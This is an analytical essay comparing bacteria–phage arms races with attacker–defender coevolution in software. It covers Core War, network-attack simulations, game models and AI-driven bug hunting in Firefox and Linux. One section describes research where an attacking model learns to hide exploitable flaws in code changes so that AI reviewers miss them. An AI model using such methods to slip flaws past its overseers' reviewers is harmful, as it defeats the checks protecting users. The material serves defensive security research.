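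Phages can have the advantage against another type of defense. Many bacteria have a system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of phage DNA and uses them to recognize and destroy matching DNA. Because CRISPR needs an exact match, a phage only has to change the matching part of its DNA to escape. Koskella and Brockhurst see this as a reversal of Lenski and Levin's argument. But a population of bacteria can store many different pieces. In one experiment with *Streptococcus thermophilus*, every cell had stored at least one piece of the phage's DNA after a week, and the pieces varied greatly between cells. A phage that changes one part of its DNA can then infect only some of the bacteria.

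### How mixing changes the pattern

Bacteria benefit from broad resistance only if they meet many kinds of phage. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, tested whether more encounters would turn the fluctuating selection seen in soil into an arms race. They put *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 into trays, each holding 100 grams of compost, with a natural community of soil microbes. They left six trays undisturbed and stirred another six every day. In a third treatment, they continuously shook six bottles of soil and water and moved half of each culture to a fresh bottle about every five days.

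In time-shift tests over two weeks, bacteria in both sets of trays resisted phages from their own date better than earlier or later ones, which points to fluctuating selection. In the shaken bottles, resistance and infectivity both increased over time, as in an arms race. Stirring once a day was therefore not enough to change the pattern in the trays.

Shaking might have worked by releasing nutrients from the soil, so Gómez and colleagues added nutrient broth to other trays. The pattern did not change. The broth increased the number of bacteria but reduced the number of phages, whereas shaking increased both. The researchers concluded that the important factor was how often bacteria and phages met. The extra test supports this, but unlike the trays, the bottles held mostly water and received fresh soil. Over only two weeks, part of a slow cycle could also look like an arms race.

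The broth result differs from that of the experiment by Lopez Pascua and colleagues, in which more food favored an arms race. This is probably because their populations lived in liquid, where additional bacteria easily come into contact with phages, while many bacteria in soil are stuck to particles.

Gómez and colleagues also simulated bacteria and phages on a grid. When infection was unlikely, mixing moved the bacteria from fluctuating selection toward an arms race. When infection was likely, an arms race occurred with or without mixing. The simulated phages evolved to infect more types of bacteria in every case, but phage infectivity in the experiment's trays did not change significantly, so this result matches the experiment only loosely.

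More encounters do not necessarily help the phages. Bacteria in the shaken bottles were more resistant on average than those in the trays. Jdeed and colleagues report that shaking can double the speed of coevolution in rich broth, but that the phage went extinct when the same bacterium and phage were shaken for 21 days in a poor medium.

### Food that comes and goes

Resistance needs time to spread, and a change in conditions can interrupt that spread. In *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013) moved populations of *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 between rich broth and broth with a tenth of the nutrients. Some populations switched at every transfer, others at every second or every fourth. A comparison group always received broth of the average strength. Each treatment had six populations, and the experiment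 ran for 16 transfers, or about 120 bacterial generations.

Resistance evolved most slowly in the populations that switched at every transfer. In those that switched every four transfers, both resistance and infectivity evolved faster than in the comparison group, which had steady conditions. In the end, however, phages in the comparison group could infect the most types of bacteria, and the bacteria there resisted the most types of phage, though the difference in resistance between treatments was on the edge of statistical significance.

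To find out why the timing mattered, Harrison and colleagues measured how long a beneficial mutation takes to spread through a whole population (a selective sweep). They mixed ordinary bacteria with a version that forms blue colonies. When one bacterium gains a resistance mutation and its descendants take over, nearly the whole population ends up the same color. In rich broth with phages, a sweep took about 3.5 transfers, or 26 generations. In poor broth, no sweep finished within ten transfers.

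A population that switches every four transfers therefore gets about 30 generations of rich food at a time, just long enough for a sweep. One that switches at every transfer gets only seven or eight generations, and the poor period that follows favors bacteria without fitness-reducing resistance. This explanation fits the numbers well, but Harrison and colleagues timed the sweeps under constant conditions, so they did not directly observe a change of food interrupting one.

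### One phage or two

The variety of opponents also matters. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) let *P. fluorescens* coevolve with two versions of Φ2, separately and together. The versions differed by only eight small genetic changes. Each of the three treatments had 12 populations and lasted 12 days. The researchers tested bacteria and phages from days 4, 8 and 12 against each other.

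With one phage, the bacteria and the phage entered an arms race. The estimated chance that a bacterium was susceptible to the first version fell from 3.2% on day 4 to 0.3% on day 8 and 0.05% on day 12. For the second version, it fell from 0.4% on day 4 to 0.03% on day 12. With both phages present, the bacteria quickly became resistant, but their resistance did not improve significantly after day 4.

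The phages improved in all three treatments. Their estimated chance of infecting a bacterium was 0.05% for phages from day 4, 0.4% for day 8 and 1.5% for day 12. Where both versions were present, the bacteria had stopped improving, so the phages gained on them, and at each successive date more of the bacteria were susceptible to phages from the same day. The bacteria were still far ahead, since 91% of those sampled from this treatment were resistant, slightly more than in the other two. The evolutionary advantage that Castledine and colleagues see for the phages describes the direction of change over 12 days, not which side was ahead.

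They think the bacteria stalled because the same mutations could not protect them against both versions of the phage. In a preliminary test, bacteria that had become resistant to the second version were still susceptible to the first, and only about half of those resistant to the first also resisted the second. Resistance to both may also have reduced the bacteria's fitness too much.

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In one that Jdeed and colleagues describe, five phages attacked *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* together, and the contest shifted from fluctuating selection to an arms race because the pressure to become resistant was stronger. Those phages attached to several different structures, which should have made it harder for one mutation to stop them all, so the explanation for the two versions of Φ2 does not easily apply. In *Pseudomonas syringae*, a larger mixture of phages also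 led to faster resistance. The number of phages alone is not yet enough to predict which side will benefit.

### Speed, variation and what each side has to lose

Phages usually have shorter generations and larger populations than bacteria, and they mutate faster. Jdeed and colleagues give about 1 mutation per 10 billion DNA letters copied for bacteria and 1 to 8 per 10 million for some phages. The difference per individual is smaller because a bacterium has much more DNA. At these rates, a bacterium with 5 million letters would have about 0.0005 new mutations each time it copied its DNA. The *Salmonella* phage in Chen and colleagues' experiment has about 41,000 letters and would have 0.004 to 0.03 mutations per copy, roughly 8 to 66 times as many.

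These figures include all mutations, while Lenski and Levin's argument concerns only useful ones. Phages can mutate more often and still rarely produce the change they need. More mutations can even be a handicap. Jdeed and colleagues cite experiments in which *P. fluorescens* populations carrying many harmful mutations evolved less resistance than others. Biologists have measured mutation rates directly, but the idea that short generations give phages the lead rests mainly on theory.

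Migration can bring in useful variants from elsewhere. Koskella and Brockhurst report that coevolution speeds up when less than about 1% of a population migrates per generation, and that the side that migrates adapts faster. Above about 10%, the populations become so similar that migrants bring few new variants, and coevolution is no faster than in isolated populations.

Comparing how well phages infect local and foreign bacteria also gives some idea of which side is ahead. In laboratory experiments, phages often do particularly badly against the bacteria they evolved with. In soil near Oxford, however, phages infected bacteria from their own sample better than bacteria collected a centimeter or more away, which suggests that the local bacteria could not evolve resistance fast enough. But in the sea, most of the *Synechococcus* bacteria in one study resisted the phages around them.

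The two sides can also differ in what they lose when they fail. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that a rabbit chased by a fox is running for its life, while the fox is running only for its dinner. A fox that loses the chase can still have young later, so selection should favor improvements in escape more strongly than improvements in pursuit, and prey should tend to stay ahead. They called this the life-dinner principle. But they also noted that when a predator is rare, most prey never meet it, so selection for defense is weak.

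The life-dinner principle does not transfer neatly to lytic phages. An infected bacterium usually dies, but a phage that never infects a cell leaves no descendants, so the stakes are as high for the phage as for the bacterium. When encounters are rare, many bacteria reproduce without ever meeting a phage, while every phage still has to find a host. Gómez and colleagues suggest this difference as a reason their simulated phages always evolved to infect more types of bacteria. The principle therefore cannot explain why bacteria so often win in flasks, and Lenski and Levin's argument explains those wins better.

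The table compares these conditions. "Pattern" means the course of coevolution, and the last column distinguishes experimental measurements from claims that rest mainly on biologists' arguments.

| Condition | Effect on the pattern | Side favored | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance is costly | Cycles or coexistence instead of an arms race | Phages, because sensitive bacteria survive | Many measurements of cost; few experiments link its size to the outcome |
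| Bacteria can cheaply lose the receptor | Escalation stops early | Bacteria | Seen in several pairs; the seven-year wait is an estimate, and other pairs coevolved for longer |
| Continuous mixing in soil and water | Fluctuating selection becomes an arms race | Neither clearly, though average resistance rises | One controlled experiment with six populations per treatment, and a simulation |
| Plentiful food in liquid | More arms races | Neither clearly | Five of six populations against two of six, and a model; no such effect in soil |
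| Rapid changes in food | Slower escalation | Neither clearly | One controlled experiment; the interrupted sweeps are an inference |
| Two similar phages instead of one | Bacteria stop improving while phages continue | Phages gain, but most bacteria stay resistant | Twelve populations per treatment over 12 days; other phage mixtures had the opposite effect |
| Limited migration | Faster coevolution | The side that migrates | Several laboratory experiments |
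| Short generations and frequent mutation | Faster adaptation | Phages | Mutation rates measured; effect on the outcome mainly argued |
| One side has more to lose | Stronger selection on that side | Prey over predators; unclear for bacteria and phages | Mainly argued |

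## Arms races between computer programs, and how far the biology carries over

Computer scientists run the same kind of contest between programs, and in some of these contests the programs attack and defend simulated networks. The researchers can save an exact copy of every competitor and replay any match.

### How programs evolve against each other

Competitive coevolution improves two sets of programs by making them compete. *From Biological to Computational Arms Races* (O'Reilly and Hemberg, 2020) describes a version for cybersecurity in which attackers act as predators and defenders as prey. Each engagement between an attack and a defense has a measurable result.

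The computer starts with a population of random attacks and a population of random defenses. It runs engagements between them and scores each program on its results. It then copies high-scoring attacks more often than low-scoring ones and varies the copies, either by changing a part at random (mutation) or by combining parts of two programs (crossover). The best new attack replaces the worst old one if it does better. The computer then does the same with the defenses, and repeats the whole procedure for a set number of generations.

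Suppose three attacks each meet three defenses, and 1 means that the attack succeeds:

| | Defense X | Defense Y | Defense Z | Attack's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Attack B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Attack C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Attack A has the best average, while B and C tie. But C is the only attack that gets past defense Z. If the computer happens to discard C, and Z then spreads through the defenders, every remaining attack fails and scores zero. The scores no longer distinguish a slightly better attack from a worse one, so the attackers stop improving. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) calls this disengagement. It can also happen when opponents are too weak, because a side that always wins gains nothing by changing.

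They list three other common failures. The populations can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, without improving overall. A program can overspecialize, learning to beat some opponents but not the rest. A population can also forget how to beat an opponent it once beat. A biologist would recognize cycling and forgetting as signs of fluctuating selection, but an engineer who wants a generally strong program has to prevent them. The usual remedy is to keep an archive of old opponents and make new programs compete against those too. Keeping some low-scoring programs also helps, and would have preserved attack C.

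Testing every program in these contests against every opponent takes 100 engagements per generation with ten programs on each side, and 10,000 with a hundred on each side. Giving each program a single opponent takes far fewer engagements, but its score then depends heavily on which opponent it drew. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, warn that the cost grows quickly when every engagement requires a call to a language model.

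### Language models in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs, called warriors, compete inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory typically has 8,000 cells arranged in a circle, each holding one instruction, and the warriors take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponents' code, and wins by making the others crash while it keeps running.

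In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. A run begins with one warrior. In the first round, the model proposes many changes to candidate programs, and the simulator keeps the programs that do best against the starting warrior. The winner joins the list of opponents and stays unchanged from then on. Each later round looks for a warrior that does well in a battle with all the warriors on the list.

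The score rewards both surviving and eliminating others. A battle between two warriors is worth two points, spread evenly over its length and shared equally at each moment among the warriors still running. If one crashes halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and its opponent with 1.5. To keep the candidates varied, the researchers sorted them by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, then kept the best of each kind. Results got worse when they kept only the best candidate overall.

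As a baseline, the researchers ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Warriors that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. After evolution, 96.3% of the human-written warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human-written ones, so most evolved warriors were specialists against the opponent they had evolved to beat.

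The main experiment ran for multiple rounds from 96 starting warriors. Generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that an evolved warrior could beat or tie, rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior, which the researchers picked as an example, beat 80% of the human-written ones. Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, although their code did not. This convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

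They also counted cycles, meaning sets of three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. When each new warrior faced up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest, the number of cycles fell by 77%.

The rise in generality resembles an arms race, but only the newest warrior can adapt, while its opponents stay fixed. Some of the slowdown in later rounds also comes from the study's setup, because adding one opponent changes a long list less than a short one. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary by the company behind the study, suggests letting many populations adapt at once, as they do in the real world. The result on cycles is still relevant to software, where old attacks remain available and defenders who must keep withstanding them have less opportunity to forget how.

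### Simulated attacks on networks

O'Reilly and colleagues built RIVALS to study attacks on computer networks. Its attacks and defenses follow a grammar, a set of rules for combining building blocks, so that a random change still produces a program that runs. For each engagement, the system installs the defense, starts a task for the network to complete and launches the attack. It scores the attack on disrupting the task and the defense on completing it, and can also count the resources each side uses. Because people choose the building blocks, RIVALS can find new combinations of them but not an entirely new kind of attack.

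The researchers used it to study problems including denial-of-service attacks, which overload a network until it cannot serve its users. They see a real arms race in the history of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that carried out such attacks. Mirai shrank when defenders repelled it, then grew back after its operators adapted.

*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed simulation of four connected networks. A team of five programs defends the networks, a team of six attacks them, and simulated users try to work. When users cannot work, defenders lose points and attackers gain them. In some runs one side evolved while the other followed fixed rules, and in others both evolved. Each population had only ten teams, and the researchers repeated each run six times.

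A side that evolved alone reached higher scores and held them for longer than one whose opponent was also evolving. When both sides evolved, their scores fluctuated within a narrower range. The lower peaks don't necessarily mean that the teams were less capable, because their opponents were improving too. The fluctuations don't prove fluctuating selection either. Hemberg and colleagues did not test the finished teams against opponents from outside the run, so the scores don't show whether either side kept its old abilities.

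### Games in which attackers copy what pays

Evolutionary game theory leaves out the details of the programs and studies how common each behavior becomes when people copy whatever brings higher returns. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two infinitely large populations. Each attacker either attacks or does not, each organization either defends itself or does not, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. As in Murphy and Stone's model, an attack is worthwhile only if its expected return exceeds its cost. If a defense stops a fraction *v* of attacks, attacking a defended organization stops being worthwhile once *v* exceeds 1 − *c*/*b*, where *b* is the benefit of a successful attack and *c* is the cost of trying. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.2, defenses have to stop more than 80% of attacks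 to make attacking a losing choice. If AI halves the attacker's cost, they have to stop more than 90%.

The researchers drew 100,000 random combinations of costs, benefits and success rates and calculated which outcome each would settle into. In the most common outcome, which was stable in 39.8% of combinations, every organization defends itself and every attacker attacks. Defense without attacks was second, and attacks on undefended organizations were third. Even a small expected fine for attackers made defense without attacks the most common outcome. The journal version, *Co-evolutionary dynamics of attack and defence in cybersecurity* (2026), adds that raising the success rate of defenses from 20% to 80% cuts successful attacks by nearly half.

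The 39.8% describes the researchers' sample of games, not the chance of permanent conflict in the real world, and some results follow from the limits they set. In their sample, attacking an undefended organization always benefits the attacker, so peace without defenses can never be stable. Organizations are also better off defended even when nobody attacks, so they never have a reason to drop their defenses when attacks are rare, which rules out cycles. An arms race in the biologists' sense is also impossible, because nobody in the model can become better at attacking or defending. The researchers compare their results with records of real incidents, in which smaller organizations suffered more attacks, but many other models would predict the same pattern.

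*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a later model to test the effect of who meets whom. Each participant could both attack and defend. When everyone could meet everyone, attackers and defenders coexisted under a wide range of conditions. On a grid where each participant met only four neighbors, defenders formed clusters, and those who defended without attacking took over much more often. However, the grid had 10,000 participants and the population without a grid had only 100, so chance may have obscured the results in the smaller population.

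*Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?* (Li and Liao, 2025) simulates one ransomware gang and many targets, all of which improve their AI over time. An attack succeeds with probability 1 − *e*^(−*A*/*D*), where *A* is the gang's AI level and *D* the target's. Attacks succeed 63% of the time when the levels are equal, and still succeed 39% of the time when the target's level is twice the gang's. The gang usually ends up with the better AI. Li and Liao think this is probably because the gang learns from its dealings with every target, while each target learns only from attacks on itself. Defenders who share what they learn could therefore do better than the simulation suggests.

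### Predictions from bacteria to software

The game models show who attacks when abilities are fixed or follow a simple formula. The experiments with bacteria and phages show under what conditions abilities build up, so they may be more useful for predicting escalation, provided those conditions have counterparts in software.

Mixing corresponds to exposure, or how often attackers reach a system. Constant contact with phages produced an arms race in the shaken bottles of soil and water, so an email server open to the whole internet should build up broad and lasting defenses. An isolated factory's control system should be adapted to the few threats that reach it and weak against others.

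The burden that resistance places on bacteria corresponds to lost function or speed in software. A security measure may slow a program, block a useful feature or interrupt people with false alarms. If software behaved like bacteria, owners would drop the burdensome protections whenever attacks became rare and keep the others, and old attacks would then work again.

False alarms can be a serious problem. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained an AI system to review changes to code. At one setting it caught 84% of the flawed changes and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. If one change in a hundred is flawed, about 92% of the system's alarms would be false, and a busy team might well switch it off.

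The supply of mutations corresponds to search effort, meaning the number of attacks or fixes each side can try. More computing power and better models should help a side adapt faster, but only if it can find the changes it needs. Phages mutate more often than bacteria, yet a bacterium can still defeat them by losing the receptor they attach to. Likewise, a defender who can remove the feature under attack might win with much less searching than the attacker.

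Migration corresponds to sharing tools and information. The microbes that migrated adapted faster, so the side that shares more of what it learns should improve faster. This fits Li and Liao's explanation for the gang's success.

### Where software differs

Resistance takes many generations to spread through a population of bacteria, but a software maker can send one patch to every machine. Most patches also cause little trouble once installed, so owners have no reason to remove them when attacks become rare. The prediction about costs should therefore apply mainly to measures that cause trouble every day, such as protections that slow software down and reviewers that raise false alarms.

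*Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues, 2021) suggests that automated defenses may end up blocking all network traffic outside narrow, changing limits. This would restrict attackers but also make the network less flexible for its users, so owners might loosen the limits whenever attacks became rare.

Old attacks can also survive even when keeping a patch has no drawbacks, because unpatched machines can support them, much as sensitive bacteria on the walls of a flask can support phages. Unlike phages, which can't learn from resistant bacteria, attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch. A patch that protects one defender can therefore put another who hasn't installed it in more danger, an effect that none of the laboratory experiments included.

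Planning weakens the prediction about exposure. Bacteria are under no selection pressure to resist a phage they never meet, but developers can look for flaws before anyone attacks and can practice against their own attackers. Pahwa and colleagues found that this practice works better when the attacker also adapts. On programs it had not seen in training, their reviewer scored 64.8% after training against an adapting attacker and 60.8% after training against an unchanging one. Guessing would score 50%. An isolated factory could therefore have strong defenses if its suppliers practiced enough. Exposure probably still matters because attacks reveal weaknesses and lead owners to spend money, but it does not determine the pattern as directly as shaking did in the soil experiment.

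The prediction about search effort still applies, but in a different form. Bacteria and phages each have their own mutation rates, which can give one side a lasting advantage. But if attackers and defenders use the same AI model, neither has access to better ideas, and one side's advantage comes from how much it spends, what code it can see and how quickly it acts on what it finds. A shared model may also have shared weaknesses. Pahwa and colleagues argue that when models from one family both write and review code, the reviewer is least able to catch the mistakes the writer tends to make. They give this as a reason for their training method, not as one of its results.

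Faster searching speeds up some parts of the contest more than others. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect automation to shorten the cycle of attack and response from months to hours or even milliseconds. That is plausible for filters that retrain themselves, but much less so for patches that owners have to test and install.

The prediction about sharing holds up best, since both sides can copy information far more easily than microbes can migrate. But it leaves open which side will share more. Criminals sell tools to one another, while companies may hide attacks to protect their reputations. On the other hand, a software maker can learn from attacks on any of its customers and protect them all with one update.

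### A time-shift test for attack tools

Unlike human attackers of the past, old AI attack agents can still be available for testing. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its tests. Anyone who has both can store them and run them again years later, much as a biologist thaws a frozen phage.

A researcher could choose four dates, six months apart, and save one agent and one defense from each. Each defense would be a program with all the patches available on its date, plus the tools that monitored it. Each agent would attack each defense in an isolated copy of the system, with the same limits on time and computing. That makes 16 pairings, or 1,600 attacks if each pairing gets 100 attempts. With that many attempts per pairing, a measured success rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so detecting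 small differences would take more attempts.

In an arms race, later agents would do better against any given defense, and later defenses would stop more of any given agent's attacks. In fluctuating selection, some old agents would do better against new defenses than against those from in between, because the defenders had dropped or forgotten a protection. To see which side was gaining, the researcher would compare agents with defenses of the same date. If the agents' success rate rose from 20% at the first date to 40% at the last, the attackers would have gained, even if both sides had improved.

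Raj and Deb describe another measure, which compares each side's score against a cooperative opponent with its score after both sides have adapted. If an attacker's score falls from 90 to 60 and a defender's from 95 to 85, on comparable scales, the attacker is under more pressure. Researchers have used the measure in simulated war games, and Raj and Deb propose applying it to attacks on language models.

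Later agents would have an unfair advantage if their models had been trained on descriptions of an old program's flaws, because they could succeed from memory. The researcher could add new flaws, absent from any model's training data, to copies of each version and report those results separately. Repeating the whole test with each date's model in the same harness would also help separate improvements in the models from improvements in the tools around them. A benchmark on which each new model attacks the same network covers only the attacker's half of the question, because the defense never changes.

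Pahwa and colleagues came closest to the full test. They gave an attacking model a known type of flaw and a place to put it in Grimoire, a real open-source bookmark manager. The model wrote a code change containing the flaw, and a defending model reviewed the change. The attacker scored only if a real exploit worked and at least some of a group of defenders failed to recognize the flaw. Both sides trained together for 1,000 rounds. The researchers saved versions along the way and tested them against each other, using 120 working attacks for each pairing.

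Later defenders caught more of the earlier attackers' flaws, and later attackers got more flaws past earlier defenders. Yet attackers facing defenders from the same stage of training succeeded about 14% of the time, with no clear trend. An arms race between evenly matched sides should produce this pattern. Some versions also seemed to do unusually well or badly against particular opponents, which suggests they had specialized as well as improved. But the versions came from one training run, not from different years, and the attackers never had to find a flaw themselves.

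There is also a partial test on real network traffic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used recordings from Locked Shields, a large annual exercise in which one group of people attacks networks and others defend them. They trained one detector on malicious and ordinary traffic from 2017 and another on traffic from 2018. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the 2017 detector scored 0.985 on its own year and 0.968 on 2018. The 2018 detector scored 0.996 on its own year and 0.971 on 2017.

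Each detector did best in its own year, as expected under fluctuating selection. But the ordinary traffic had changed along with the attacks, and the researchers did not know enough about either side's methods to attribute the difference to coevolution. Two years are also too few to reveal a cycle. Nobody appears to have published a test that pairs attack agents from several dates with the real defenses of those dates.

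## How AI finds flaws, and whether the supply runs out

Attackers and defenders can both pay for more searching, but which flaws they find depends on the method. For years the main automated method was fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, usually altered copies of valid ones, and records those that make it crash. Fuzzing would probably have caught the mistake in the invented image library, because randomly changing the size a file declares is enough to trigger it.

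Fuzzing does much worse when a flaw needs several unlikely conditions at once. One flaw in the Firefox browser appeared only on a web page with a table that used a rare setting and had more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers missed it for years, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. (Mozilla is the organization that makes Firefox.)

In 2020 Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how quickly the returns from fuzzing diminish, using almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding each additional flaw in the same time might require doubling the number of machines again. At that rate, ten more would take 1,024 times as many machines.

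### How a model tests its own guesses

A language model can read code and work out which unlikely conditions would break it. Mozilla first tried this with models such as GPT-4, which read risky code and reported whatever looked wrong. Too many of the reports were false alarms. A convincing report takes very little effort to generate, but an engineer has to work through the code to show that it is mistaken.

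A harness removes most false alarms by making the model demonstrate each flaw. In Mozilla's version, each job runs on its own temporary machine and covers one file. Mozilla essentially tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model reads the file, guesses where the mistake is and writes an input that should trigger it. It then runs Firefox on that input while a monitoring tool checks for memory misuse, such as reading memory the program has already freed. If nothing happens, the model revises the guess or drops it. The system then removes duplicates of known bugs, and engineers triage the rest.

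Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this kind of checking tool a "task verifier". In early 2026, its researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for flaws, and the model reported its first after twenty minutes. It produced fifty more crashing inputs while they were still confirming and reporting that flaw. The researchers eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. A repeatable crash proves that something is wrong, but only 22 of the reports, about a fifth, described security flaws.

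The harness also needs a failure that a computer can recognize, such as misused memory. But a program that shows a file to the wrong person may run without any error, so the harness would need a rule about who is allowed to see the file. Models do find some flaws of this sort. Recognizing one in Mozilla's published sample required judging whether a privileged part of the browser should trust an image sent by a less privileged part.

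Once a harness works, its owner can easily swap in a newer model. Mozilla found that each upgrade made the system better at spotting possible bugs, building test cases and explaining the results.

### Firefox before and after April 2026

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month throughout 2025. Anthropic's two-week search found 22 flaws, about a month's worth, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. Its total fixes rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026.

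Mozilla then got early access to a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that this model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla found another 111 itself, in addition to the 271. Mythos Preview found about a third of the 111, and Mozilla fixed those in releases other than version 150. Other models in the same harness found another third, and fuzzing and other older methods found the rest. Models in the harness therefore found about 345 of the bugs fixed in April. Mozilla's older methods still found about 37, more than the total for a typical month in 2025.

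The jump reflects extra work as well as better tools, because more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla rates the severity of a flaw by its symptoms and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it, usually without writing an exploit to check.

Later figures count the catalog (CVE) entries in each release, and one entry can cover many bugs. In version 150, three entries covered 316 bugs that Mozilla had found internally. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each such bug. Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September.

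The May counts below come from Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051935* (2026), and the summer counts come from Mozilla's advisories (2026). The autumn counts come from two Japanese news sites, 窓の杜 (*「Firefox 156」が正式公開*, *「Firefox 158」が正式公開* and *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, all 2026) and Security NEXT (*ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026).

| Firefox version | Release date in 2026 | CVE entries | Source |
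|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | May 19 | 31 | Cybersecurity Help |
| 152 | June 16 | 40, including 3 groups of bugs | Mozilla |
| 153 | July 21 | 63, including 3 groups | Mozilla |
| 154 | August 18 | 58, including 4 groups | Mozilla |
| 156 | September 15 | 73 | 窓の杜 |
| 158 | October 13 | 77 | 窓の杜 |
| 159 | October 27 | 167 | Security NEXT |
| 160 | November 10 | 99 | 窓の杜 |

The rise over the summer and autumn does not show that Mozilla was finding more flaws. The groups in the summer releases could have covered any number of bugs, and splitting them up later would have raised the count by itself. More frequent releases lower the count per version, because they spread the same fixes over more versions.

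October is the best month to compare with April because the table includes both of October's main releases, which together had 244 entries. If each entry stood for one bug, Mozilla fixed about 40% fewer than in April but still roughly ten times as many as in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla rated 65% of the flaws in version 159 as high severity, about the same share as in April, when it was 66% of 271.

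In late November, Firefox's team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

### The Linux kernel and other software

CVEs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, also rose steeply. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's maintainers, charted about 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), but the great majority are low-priority or affect obsolete code. Maintainers removed dozens of flaws by deleting some of that code, including the whole subsystem for ISDN, an old standard for digital telephone lines.

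These counts combine the effects of better models, better harnesses and more people searching. Work at Arizona State University gives some idea of how much the harness matters. Yan Shoshitaishvili described it in August at Black Hat, a security conference, and WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* summarizes the talk. His team compared its results with a newspaper report that Claude Mythos had found 479 flaws in the kernel. The team found about 300 with earlier GPT models, and attributed the difference to the workflows, or planned sequences of steps, that Mythos used. After adding similar workflows to three GPT models, the team found about 600. It then trained the models on the properties of known flaws and found about 1,000.

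Older models thus found more flaws than a newer one after people improved how they used the older models. The totals are approximate, and WeLiveSecurity does not report how severe the flaws were or how many were also among the 479. The search reached a limit before the flaws ran out, because the team found them faster than it could research and propose fixes.

Other software makers reported similar increases. According to 何, Google fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using its Gemini models to automate the discovery, triage and patching of Chrome flaws. Also in June, notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity, which *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) puts at roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

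### The claim that defenders can find every flaw

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published with Firefox version 150, says that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will now be able to find them all. It argues that attackers could spend months of an expert's time on one flaw that automated tools were unlikely to catch, while defenders could not give every part of the browser that much attention. If a model can find whatever an expert can, attackers lose this advantage.

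In support of the claim, Mozilla says its engineers had seen no category of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not. Nor had they seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. They expect this to remain true of later models, because software like Firefox is designed in separate parts so that people can reason about it.

Neither observation shows that the supply will run out. A model can recognize every kind of flaw and still miss many individual ones. A model about as good as the best researchers probably won't find flaws that they can't, so its results cannot show whether such flaws exist. Two weeks after Mozilla announced the 271 flaws, its engineers wrote that they still had more to find.

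Josh Aas is more cautious in the Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). He agrees that a program contains a finite number of flaws, but points out that developers who reached zero probably couldn't know it. He guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove as much as 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. He offers no measurements, and nobody can check the percentage without knowing how many flaws existed at the start.

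Aas also warns that some projects lack the money, staff or interest for a thorough search, and he expects the vast majority of those to be extremely vulnerable. So even if flaws become scarce in Firefox, attackers may find plenty in other projects.

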